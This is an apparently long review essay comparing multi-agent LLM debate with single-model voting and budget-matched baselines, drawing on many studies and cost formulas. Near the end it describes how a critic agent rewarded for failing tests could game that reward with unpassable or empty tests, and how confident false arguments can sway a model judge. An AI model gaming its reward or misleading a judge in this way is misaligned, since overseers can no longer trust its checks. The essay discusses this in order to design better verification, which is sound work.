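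Reasoning models seem to create panels without being prompted to. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found much more variety of personality and expertise in the reasoning of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, than in that of ordinary models. It proposes that rewarding reasoning that leads to right answers, as reinforcement learning does, may also favour internal argument. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a later paper from the same research team, claims that this conversational structure causes the models' advantage on hard problems, and cites experiments that amplified the conversation. Such experiments can show that more internal argument helps, but they can't as easily show that it explains the whole advantage, because a model that argues more may also do more reasoning of other kinds.

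If the claim is right, it strengthens the case for the single model, because something like a debate can take place in one context. It also suggests that an explicit panel may add little when the model's reasoning already includes such a debate. But a simulated security engineer still lacks the separate context and enforced rules that the critic has in the game.

### Several samples and a vote

A vote helps when right answers are more common than any one wrong answer. It can't help when the right answer is absent, and it often fails when the right answer is present but rare. For example, at least one of ten first-round answers from Ministral was right on 57% of GSM-Hard questions, but a vote among the ten was right on only 27.7%, compared with 24.7% for one answer. For code, the orchestrator can often do better by running tests and choosing a patch that passes, provided the tests catch the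 bug.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's isolated self-correction combines a vote with two rounds of revision, and for Qwen on GSM-Hard the revision mattered more. Qwen's ten first answers included a correct one on only 39.7% of the questions, so a vote at that stage could not have scored higher. After the revisions, the vote scored 61.0%. The revision rounds therefore added at least 21 points, though some of that gain may have come from their prompts no longer imposing the four-line limit.

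Isolated self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, though the two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. It used 30% to 45% as many tokens as debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a placebo debate, in which each agent read reasoning about unrelated questions. On GSM-Hard, Qwen scored 63.2% in the placebo debate and 58.8% in the real one, so the content of the other agents' messages gave it no visible advantage.

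Some of their other results are less favourable to the single model. When they made Qwen's sampling more random, its accuracy on MMLU-Hard under isolated self-correction fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, slightly below debate at 61.7%. A debate between copies of Llama and copies of Ministral reached 62.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 48.3% for Ministral using isolated self-correction. That debate result came from a single run on 100 questions, and the same mixed team did worse than Ministral alone on MMLU-Hard. Still, a single-model system can't have the advantage of drawing on two different models.

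They also tested Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, which is closer to how current models work. On GSM-Hard, a single answer scored 70.0%, a vote among ten answers 73.0%, isolated self-correction 73.6% and debate 72.0%. On MMLU-Hard, the same four conditions scored 85%, 86%, 87% and 90%. Voting added only one to three points. Debate's three-point lead on 100 MMLU-Hard questions is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that results from models without a thinking mode will carry over to models with one.

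These debates had no assigned critic, no stakes and no test runs. Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that adversarial roles would not solve the problems they found, but they call this argument speculative. Their single-model systems could also have been stronger, since none combined the extended prompt with a vote or included worked examples.

For the login patch, a stronger system would start with a neutral task statement and a worked example, and use a reasoning model with a large thinking budget. Several threads would each write a patch, run their own tests and revise once. Other threads would write tests from the bug report alone, and the orchestrator would choose the patch that passed the most of these tests. This would still be a single-model system, but it would use many times as much compute as one answer, so a fair comparison would allow the game the same amount.

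## Comparing the two systems at equal cost

A multi-agent game may beat a single answer only because it uses more model calls. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models on arithmetic, school mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense. A single answer was right 80.4% of the time on average. When three copies of the same model debated for three rounds, accuracy rose to 84.4%. But that debate produces nine answers, and a vote among nine independent answers from one model was right 84.8% of the time, so the agents didn't need to read each other's answers to achieve the gain.

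The vote and the debate generated about the same number of tokens, but the debaters also had to read one another's answers, so the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. To compare two systems fairly, we need to specify whether we are matching tokens generated, total tokens processed, or running time.

### Six costs and a matching formula

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison can hold equal:

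- thinking tokens
- total tokens, counting everything that every call reads or writes
- money
- time, either summed over all the calls or measured from start to finish
- independent samples
- calls to outside tools, including test runs and other external verifiers

Experimenters can rarely match all six resources at once, so the *PACE* method requires them to choose which ones to match before they see any results. They should report the other resources or state that they didn't measure them. The right resources to match depend on what the developer needs. If the login patch can wait until morning, money probably matters more than time.

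Matching total tokens takes some arithmetic. Suppose the prompt is c tokens long and an answer is ℓ tokens long, so one independent sample uses c + ℓ tokens. A debate among K agents over T rounds contains K × T answers, each of which uses at least that many. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others gave in the previous round, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens over the whole debate. Dividing the total by c + ℓ gives the number of independent samples that the same tokens would buy:

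k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) is the answer's share of one sample's tokens.

With five agents, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt, r is 0.5 and k = 15 + 40 × 0.5 = 35, so a debate with 15 model calls should be compared with a vote among 35 samples. If the prompt is nine times as long as an answer, r is 0.1 and k falls to 19. If the agents reread all earlier rounds each time, the second term of the formula becomes ½K²T(T − 1)r. With r at 0.5, k is then 52.5, so the vote should use 52 or 53 samples.

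Two systems that use the same number of tokens can differ in price, because providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In the 35-sample example, the debate reads 55 prompts' worth of text and writes 15 answers, while the vote reads 35 prompts and writes 35 answers. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the debate costs about as much as 22 samples, so matching the systems on total tokens would give the single model a larger budget in dollars.

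### What a win can prove

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts comparisons into four lettered categories by the baseline the game has to beat. The letters describe each comparison's design and don't rank its quality.

| Category | Baseline | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | One quick answer | The game is more accurate, possibly only because it computes more |
| B | A vote among several samples, with no check that the costs are equal | The game beats that many samples, but may have cost more |
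| C | A single-model system with the same budget or ceiling for a named resource | The game makes better use of that resource at that budget |
| D | A curve of single-model accuracy at many budgets | The game beats the curve at the game's own cost |

The rule for claiming a gain is stricter than the rule for ruling one out. The game must beat a baseline that used at least as much of every resource the experimenter chose to match. One baseline is enough to rule out a gain over the best single-model system if it did at least as well as the game and used no more of those resources. Any other result leaves the question open.

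Suppose the login game produces good patches 80% of the time and costs as much as 35 samples. If choosing among ten samples by a fixed rule gives a good patch 81% of the time, the game is no better than sampling. If it gives one 78% of the time, we can't conclude anything, because choosing among 35 samples might do better. If choosing among 35 samples also gives a good patch only 78% of the time, the game beats that baseline, although a single model that thinks for longer might still beat the game.

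Under the rule, some sceptical tests need very little extra computation. A debate's first-round answers are already independent samples, so an experimenter can take a vote among them without more model calls, as Choi and colleagues (2025) did. If that vote does as well as the full debate, the later rounds added nothing to accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, isolated self-correction scored higher than debate and used fewer tokens, which is also evidence against a gain from debate.

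Experimenters should also account for the search for a good game. If they try many designs on the same questions and report only the best one, some of its lead will be luck. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage. Ignoring the search led to a false claim of a gain 24.6% of the time.

### Nine studies in one audit

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these categories to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. Against sampled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems' accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower on average. They scored no higher than the baseline in 74% of 474 comparisons. With a rough allowance for chance, they were clearly ahead in 35 comparisons and clearly behind in 171.

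Of the 123 leads over a single pass, 53 disappeared when the comparison was with a vote instead. Only 15 of those 53 had been larger than chance could easily explain, so most were never secure. The other 70 leads survived, but that doesn't show they are gains at equal cost, because the vote may have cost less than the game.

The average depends a good deal on which studies it includes. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and its debates trailed self-consistency by 7.3 points on average. Without that paper, the overall deficit shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.9. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies by hand, the first five without a search protocol, and six of the nine are sceptical audits, so the average describes these nine studies and not the whole field.

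Who runs the comparison also matters. A multi-agent system by Ke and colleagues beat the baselines by 8.9 points in its own paper but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit.

A statistical model that allows for differences between studies estimates the average effect at −0.195 on the log-odds scale. If a single-model system is right 70% of the time, this means the game is right about 66% of the time. But the model predicts that the game could score anywhere from 58% to 73% in a new study, so the next study could find that the game is better without contradicting the audit.

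### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela predicted that dividing work among agents makes results worse. To test this, they gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same budget of thinking tokens. The questions, taken from FRAMES and the four-step portion of MuSiQue, required a chain of facts, such as finding who directed a film and then where that person was born. They ran the test on Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

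The single model could spend the whole budget in one call. In the debate, two agents answered separately and criticised each other, and an aggregator then gave the final answer. Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic worked separately in a system with parallel roles, and an aggregator then combined their outputs. Tran and Kiela also wrote a longer-thinking prompt for the single model, with instructions to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering. The table gives average accuracy over the eight pairs of model and question set.

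| Thinking-token budget | Single model | Single model, longer-thinking prompt | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 36.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 39.7% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 42.0% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Debate led by eight points at 100 tokens, then trailed by one to three points at budgets of 500 to 2,000 tokens and by less than a point above that. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token result because neither system can produce a useful chain of reasoning with so few tokens. That is a good reason for developers to ignore the result, but it doesn't explain why debate did better.

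One possible explanation is that the budgets were not equal. Debate's lead at 100 tokens averaged about 14 points for the two Gemini models and only about 2 points for the other two. Tran and Kiela warn that their count of Gemini's thinking is approximate, and that Gemini produces more visible thinking over several calls than in one call with the same requested budget. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini Flash averaged fewer than 300 thinking tokens alone but about 500 in a chain of agents. The extra thinking may account for some of debate's lead at 100 tokens, but at 1,000 tokens the chain used more thinking and still did worse.

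The 100-token budget also changes which system has the higher overall average. Debate averages 0.2 points more than the single model across all six budgets, but 1.4 points less when the 100-token budget is excluded.

Debate succeeded most consistently with the strongest model on the harder questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the ordinary single model by 3.0 to 5.1 points at every budget from 500 tokens up. The longer-thinking prompt closed much of this gap, leaving debate with a lead of at most 3.0 points and no lead at 2,000 tokens. However, the same prompt often lowered accuracy for the two open models.

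Tran and Kiela didn't include a single-model system that uses voting, so their comparison probably understates what a single model can do. But their budget counts only thinking tokens, so a developer who pays for every token might see a different ranking.

### Equal tokens on shared evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched total tokens instead, in an experiment with llama3.1:8b, a small open model with no thinking mode. Five copies of the model debated each of 250 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from MMLU-Pro for three rounds. As a baseline, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi drew 16 independent samples per question and measured the accuracy of votes using one to 16 of them. This gave a curve of accuracy against tokens, so the debate could be compared with a vote that used about as many tokens.

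The debate answered 56.7% of questions correctly and used 19,571 tokens per question, enough for about 22 samples from the single model. The single-model curve ended at 16 samples and 13,982 tokens, where accuracy was 58.1%. Debate's accuracy was 1.5 points lower before rounding, with a 95% interval for the difference from −6.5 to +3.5 points. This result is compatible with a small advantage for either system but makes a large advantage for debate unlikely. Voting on the debaters' first-round answers would have used 78.4% fewer tokens than the full debate and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference that chance could explain.

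The debate did worse on another aspect of reliability. All five debaters ended up agreeing on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, while five independent samples did so on 2.4%. The debate also had a higher calibration error, 0.271 compared with 0.079 for the samples. This is a serious drawback for a developer who treats agreement as a sign that an answer is safe to use, even if the two systems have similar accuracy.

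### Split evidence

In a second experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave the debaters a reason to talk by giving each one some information that others lacked. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. They all saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts, which favoured the right one. The group had enough evidence to find the answer if the agents shared their private facts and combined them correctly.

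Voting failed badly on this task because the shared facts led most samples to the wrong candidate, and adding more samples only strengthened that majority. A vote among 30 samples, each seeing only one agent's facts, was right 1% of the time, while debate was right 18.2% of the time with about the same number of tokens. In the comparison planned in advance, debate led the voting curve by 7.3 points, but the curve came from only five samples and far fewer tokens.

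Debate beat the vote, but this isn't much of an achievement because the vote did far worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Debate also did worse than guessing, and worse than a placebo debate that used messages from other questions and was right 24.8% of the time. A single model that saw all the facts at once was right 92.5% of the time and used only 777 tokens.

The transcripts suggest that incomplete disclosure was part of the problem, since all five agents disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of cases. When all five had chosen the wrong candidate, an individual agent changed its mind 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time in the placebo debate. Agreement among the agents seems to have kept them on the wrong answer. The placebo isn't a perfect control, though, because it used 48% more tokens than the real debate. The same four candidate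 names also appeared in every question, so the placebo messages may have pushed agents toward other candidates at random.

A smaller exploratory test, closer to the login game, split the evidence for 80 Python tasks among the agents and added a verifier. Debate beat the placebo by 8.7 points, with an interval from −1.3 to +18.8. An advantage of that size would matter to a developer, but the test was too small to establish it.

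The main results come from one small model in a preprint. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi fixed the plan before analysing the outcomes but didn't register it publicly. Newer models may be better at sharing private evidence, but we can't tell from this experiment.

### Mixed teams and full context windows

In a wider test by Ferreira and colleagues, a nine-sample vote roughly tied with debate on arithmetic, school mathematics and academic knowledge, and beat it by 2.3 points on common sense. The vote used far fewer tokens, so these results count against a gain from debate even though the total costs were unequal.

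Ferreira and colleagues' first results understated debate's accuracy because of a technical fault. A debate's transcript grows every round, and models that reason at length can fill their context window. When that happened, agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. Debate initially trailed a vote with the same sampling settings by 1.84 points on average, but by only 0.06 points after the affected tests were rerun with more room for context. In one extreme case, a model's accuracy rose from 24% to 82%. Any earlier comparison that didn't check for empty answers could have understated debate's accuracy in the same way.

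During debate, agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and changed a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% when the agents first read each other's answers, then stayed flat through the fifth round. Still, voting does about as well as debate with the same number of answers.

A game can also combine different models, which may make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine samples from the same three models. Debate was right 88.4% of the time and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (interval 0.52 to 1.61). Teams of four different models roughly tied with their votes, though one kind of four-model team beat its vote by 2.8 points on academic questions. A vote among different models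 isn't a single-model system, but its agents don't communicate, so much of the benefit of a mixed team seems to come from having different models, whether or not they debate.

These agents had no critic, no stakes and no tests to run. The study also left out code generation and the largest commercial models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because such models still make enough mistakes for an improvement to be visible.

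### Results that favour the game

Huang and Caragea (2025) found in *MADIAVE* that debate was more accurate than voting when both used the same number of model calls. They asked GPT-4o to use a product's picture and title to infer attributes missing from its shop listing, such as the neckline of a dress. On 1,610 products, a single answer was right 85.68% of the time, and a vote among ten answers was right 86.69% of the time. A five-round debate between two agents, which also takes ten calls, was right 87.91% of the time.

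That lead may be smaller than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, the same five-round debate scores 86.83%, only two or three products ahead of the vote. The scores behind the 87.91% match the best result in each product category from debates of two to five rounds. The higher figure thus seems to rely on choosing the best debate length for each category after seeing the results, which wasn't done for the vote.

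A shorter debate in the same paper is better evidence for the game. Two agents debating for two rounds scored 87.42% with only four calls, about 12 products ahead of the ten-call vote. This is a gain over the vote if calls are the resource to match. But Huang and Caragea compared several debate lengths and team sizes on the same products, and a difference of 12 products could easily be luck. Adding agents didn't help, since four agents debating for two rounds scored 85.22%, lower than a single answer.

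*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compares Pareto fronts, the sets of configurations for which no alternative uses less compute and is at least as accurate. This is useful because it covers many compute budgets instead of depending on one arbitrary choice. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took two comparisons from the paper, in which the multi-agent systems were 2.0 points ahead on average at roughly comparable compute. The audit lists both as undetermined because compute was not matched question by question. They are promising evidence for the game, but two comparisons can't outweigh the rest of the audit.

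*Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the results vary. Tran and Kiela, who cite an earlier version, say that multiple agents help mainly with weaker models or harder tasks, and that the benefit can disappear or reverse as the underlying model improves. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that on tasks with tools, the gains level off once a single agent reaches about 45% accuracy.

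The audit includes 18 comparisons by Kim and colleagues on software and terminal tasks, with the same step limit for both systems. The teams were ahead in 5 and trailed by 4.2 points on average. These tasks resemble the login example more than multiple-choice questions do. But the teams had a central agent directing the others, which is different from having a critic that gains by finding bugs. Some test sets were also small.

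### Choosing a system for each question

Averages can hide differences in which questions each system answers correctly. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a two-agent debate with a moderator. Each method could generate up to 960 tokens per question. The researchers tested two eight-billion-parameter models on MuSiQue and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

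Debate was best in only one of the four pairings of model and test: Llama on MuSiQue, where it scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with the vote. But debate wrote several times as many tokens there, because the vote's answers were short and left most of the allowance unused. Under the *PACE* rule, if written tokens are the resource to match, beating a vote that wrote fewer of them doesn't settle whether debate is better at equal cost.

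On GSM8K, Llama's debate scored 60.7%, compared with 83.3% for the vote. The token limit may have hurt the debate, since each agent had 192 tokens for its first answer while each voter had 320. An equal limit can disadvantage a system that has to divide its tokens into small portions.

Choosing the right method out of the three for each MuSiQue question would have raised accuracy about 14 points above that of the best single method, but it is hard to know beforehand which method will be right. When Llama's three votes all differed, debate corrected 16 wrong answers and made 2 right ones wrong. When all three agreed, it corrected 17 and made 18 wrong. A developer could therefore start with a vote and hold a debate only if the answers all differ. Hu and colleagues found that this rule beat the best fixed method by 1.3 points for one model and 1.7 for the other, but neither difference was statistically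 significant.

That rule would also miss many of the questions on which debate helps. In 17 of the 47 cases that debate rescued, the vote had been unanimous and wrong, so a developer who looked only for disagreement would never have sent them to debate. Hu and colleagues put the unanimous share at 66%, but that figure appears to include cases in which only two of the three votes agreed.

### Cost when a test can pick the winner

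For a task like the login patch, the orchestrator may be able to test each attempt and stop when one passes. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a way to compare systems in this situation. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, and attempts are independent, the best system for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

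−ln(1 − p) / c.

Suppose a single model produces a good patch 20% of the time for $0.20, and a game produces one 60% of the time for $1.00. For $1.00, the single model can make five attempts, with a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of producing at least one good patch, so repeated attempts by the single model are the better buy.

Dong and Shigida tested repeated sampling on 216 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, with a limit of either $2 or 50 model calls per problem. Under either limit, repeated sampling solved more problems than a software agent with the same budget that could run and debug its code. The agent still solved fewer problems when its budget was split among three separate runs. But the agent was also a single model, with access to a terminal, so the experiment compared two ways of using one model and didn't test a multi-agent game.

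In every condition, the site's own judge determined whether a solution was correct, and with repeated sampling the model could keep submitting solutions until one passed. A developer with incomplete tests would accept some bad patches, and more attempts would also increase the chance of accepting one.

The formula also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which may not be true. If the single model always solves one bug in five and never solves the other four, its average success rate is still 20%, but five attempts will solve no more bugs than one. In that case the game's 60% would be well worth a dollar, provided its critic could find the mistakes that the single model repeats.

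## Testing whether an adversarial checker adds anything

Few of the debates described so far included an adversary. They are evidence against conversation making a language model more reliable, but they are weak evidence on whether the model needs an adversary.

An adversarial checker differs from a second reader in three ways. It works in its own context, so the author's reasoning can't lead it into the same mistake. It is rewarded for finding errors. And it can block an answer, so a patch it has refuted isn't released. A debater in an ordinary debate also has its own context, but it isn't rewarded for catching errors and has only one vote among several. The power to block helps little if the checker seldom uses it, as with the lenient early evaluator in the Anthropic engineer's application builder.

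The payoff is the hardest of these to supply, because promising points in a prompt only adds more text. The score has consequences if the orchestrator uses it to decide which outputs to keep, or if training rewards high-scoring moves.

An ideal test would remove one feature at a time, for example by showing the critic the author's reasoning or by letting the author overrule the critic. None of the studies below does all of this, so the case for a checker depends on experiments that each cover part of the ideal test.

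### What exchange alone can do

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them debate. Five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, answered questions from seven tests, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The researchers took a vote on these first answers, then let the agents debate and took another vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results over the 14 pairings of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time. Voting on the first answers raised this to 74.7%, but the vote after a two-round debate was right only 71.5% of the time.

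Most of that loss comes from the arithmetic test, where Qwen scored 99% with the first vote and 76% after the debate. Without arithmetic, the vote's average lead shrinks from 3.1 points to about 1.2, and for Qwen the two methods are level. Qwen did slightly better with debate than with the vote on medicine and common sense. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate adds little than that it does harm.

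Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how agents update their beliefs. Suppose an agent's belief is a set of counters, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and the agent gives the right answer with probability 6/10. In each round it sees five answers, its own among them, and adds a counter for each. If every agent is right with probability 60%, three of the five new counters will on average be for the right answer, and the agent's belief becomes (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 60%. If four of the answers happen to be right, its belief rises to 67%. If only two are right, it falls to 53%. These movements cancel on average. In symbols, with p_t for an agent's belief in the right answer after round t,

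E[p_{t+1} | beliefs after round t] = p_t.

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The proof requires that each agent read answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer equals its own. Copies of one model meet this condition if they start with the same beliefs and all read one another's answers.

According to the theorem, exchange doesn't change the agents' average accuracy. A related result from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi explains why a vote can still get worse. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If each agent then occasionally copies the answer of another agent chosen at random, no agent becomes less accurate on average, but the answers grow more alike. Once copying has made all five agree, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the vote counts one agent's original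 answer five times.

The theorem treats every message as a vote, which is its main weakness as an argument against the login game. In the model, a critic who writes "a request with no password field gets in, and here is the request" influences the author no more than one who writes "unsafe". If good arguments move agents toward the truth more than bad arguments move them away from it, the conclusion no longer follows. Choi and colleagues checked this by tracking the five agents' average accuracy, which stayed nearly flat from round to round. But their agents had no way to test arguments, and none was assigned to attack them.

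The researchers also tried biasing the debate toward correct answers. In an idealised version, an agent that gave the right answer at any point had to keep it. With this rule, five rounds of debate with Qwen averaged 82.9% over the seven tests, compared with 76.9% for the plain vote. Applying the rule requires the answer key, so the researchers also tested two variants that used the majority's answer instead. In one, agents who agreed with the majority kept their answers. In the other, agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both variants improved on ordinary debate, but their best averages, around 76.3%, were still slightly below the plain vote. Debate can evidently do much better when right answers are identified from outside it, and the agents' majority is a poor substitute for that.

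### Abandoning right answers

Whether a round of revision helps depends on the formula given earlier, (1 − p)r − ps, where p is now the share of agents who are right, r the chance that a wrong one becomes right and s the chance that a right one becomes wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives from it a threshold, the accuracy above which another round does harm:

p* = r/(r + s).

Suppose reading the other agents' answers corrects a wrong agent 20% of the time and misleads a right agent 5% of the time. A round then raises accuracy only if accuracy starts below 0.20/0.25, or 80%. At 60% accuracy, a round corrects 8% of all answers and makes 3% wrong, a gain of five points. At 90% accuracy, it corrects 2% and makes 4.5% wrong, a loss of 2.5 points, even though a wrong agent is still four times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be misled. At these rates, further rounds move accuracy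 toward 80% from either side. A group that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round and about 85.6% after two.

This weakens the case for debate between accurate models, but the threshold depends on how often the critic's objections mislead an author who is right. If that happened only 1% of the time, the threshold would rise to about 95%. So a critic that raises few false alarms may help an accurate author more than one that finds more bugs.

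The formula assumes that r and s are the same in every round and don't depend on how many other agents agree. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that agreement matters a good deal, and that an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it. They formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, tested them on questions about common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

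Accuracy fell in 21 of their 30 combinations of team and test. The largest drop was on academic questions, where a team of one Llama and two Mistrals went from 40.0% to 28.0%. The largest gain was on the same questions, where a team with one copy of each model went from 57.8% to 63.4%. Many of the other differences are no larger than the margin of error. Across all rounds, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite in their debates.

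Not every change of answer is due to persuasion, since an agent that answered the question again without reading any messages would also sometimes change its answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that answering again produces, on average, as many changes from right to wrong as from wrong to right. It can therefore explain some of the right answers that agents abandoned, but not why harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones.

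Wynn and colleagues then told each agent that it would receive one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise its total. This payoff didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers that agents abandoned, and in many cases the number rose. The result is evidence against payoffs that exist only in the prompt, since the agents never received or lost anything. It is weaker evidence against adversarial checking, because agents were promised points for being right, not for finding another agent's error. The standard debate prompt also offered the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice", which invites agreement.

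### How many checkers five checkers are worth

A developer whose critic misses a bug might add four more critics. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of missing a given bug. All five miss it 0.24% of the time if their misses are independent, but 30% of the time if they always miss the same bugs. In the second case, the developer has paid for four critics that catch nothing the first one missed.

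A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. If K answers have the same pairwise correlation c, their average is as steady as the average of

K/(1 + (K − 1)c)

independent answers. With c at 0.6, five checkers are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes. In the experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the average correlation among 16 samples from one model was 0.49, which makes them worth about two independent answers. That figure needs some care, because part of the correlation arises simply because some questions are easy for every sample and others are hard.

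Using different models should reduce the correlation between their errors, but probably by less than a developer would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. A developer who uses the two best models available, one to write the patch and one to check it, may therefore have two models that make many of the same mistakes.

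These percentages leave out how often two models fail on the same question, so they are not the c in the formula. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes this by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on 30 questions, both are wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 6. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the models agree on 6 of their 10 shared errors, or 60%. By the 2026 measure, the figure is 6 out of 30, or 20%. Someone choosing a checker needs to know both figures, because a checker that is usually right when the author is wrong can be useful even if the two give the same wrong answer whenever both fail.

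Later work on other models finds the same tendency. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each was usually confident in it. The sample is small, and the agreement on wrong answers was not statistically significant in every comparison. Flawed questions could also explain some of the agreement.

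In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 80% of the time would be right more than 99% of the time. The paper concludes that no way of combining the answers without outside help can recover the right one. The failure of a majority vote isn't enough to establish that, but it's hard to see how a checker that shares the common misconception would do better.

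Kim and colleagues also examined using one model's answers to grade another's. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions that it got wrong. An author and a critic from the same family could have this problem in the login game, although a critic that must produce a failing test can't reject a patch just because it would have written a different one.

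### Teams of different models

Lower correlation doesn't guarantee a better team, because the added model may be less accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by pairing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B on 250 academic questions. The correlation between answers was 0.175 lower for different models than for the same model. But a vote among both models' answers beat a vote among one model's answers by only 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +2.5.

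*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* shows how much weaker partners can reduce a team's accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, the best member of one team, answered 82.6% of the academic questions correctly on its own. A vote among GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral was right only 57.8% of the time. Debate raised this to 63.4%, still far below GPT-4o-mini alone. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues also found that combining several outputs from one strong model worked better than mixing in weaker models. Ferreira and colleagues saw better results from mixed teams, but voting worked about as well as debate.

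Assigning different roles to one model takes fewer resources. Choi and colleagues assigned personas such as doctor, lawyer and programmer to copies of Qwen. On medical questions, a two-round debate among the personas scored 84.2%, while a vote scored 82.4%. On school mathematics, the vote scored 93.7%, while the best debate scored 89.0%. Personas may therefore help a debate on some subjects but not others.

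Most of these experiments gave every model a vote or let its arguments sway the others, which is a poor way to use a weak model. A critic in the login game proposes tests instead. If nine out of ten are useless, the tenth can still expose the bug, provided the orchestrator can discard the rest. A mixed team might therefore be more useful for checking than for voting, because the critic can be less accurate than the author and still find some of the errors the author misses. None of these team experiments measured whether a critic finds such errors.

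### Paying a tester to find errors

Filtering out the useless tests is hard. If the critic scores a point whenever the patch fails its test, its surest way to score is to write a test that no patch can pass. If the orchestrator penalises tests that are too hard, the critic's safest choice is a test that checks nothing and always passes. Another model could judge whether each test is fair, but the critic would then gain by persuading the judge that an unfair test is fair. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent state a true answer calmly while another defended a false one with confidence and emotion, and the judge often chose the false answer.

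One proposed design for coding agents borrows a rule from Dixit, a party game in which a player gives a clue and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players guess correctly. The orchestrator has several coders write the patch separately and accepts a new test only if most of their patches pass and at least one fails. This rule excludes tests that always fail or always pass.

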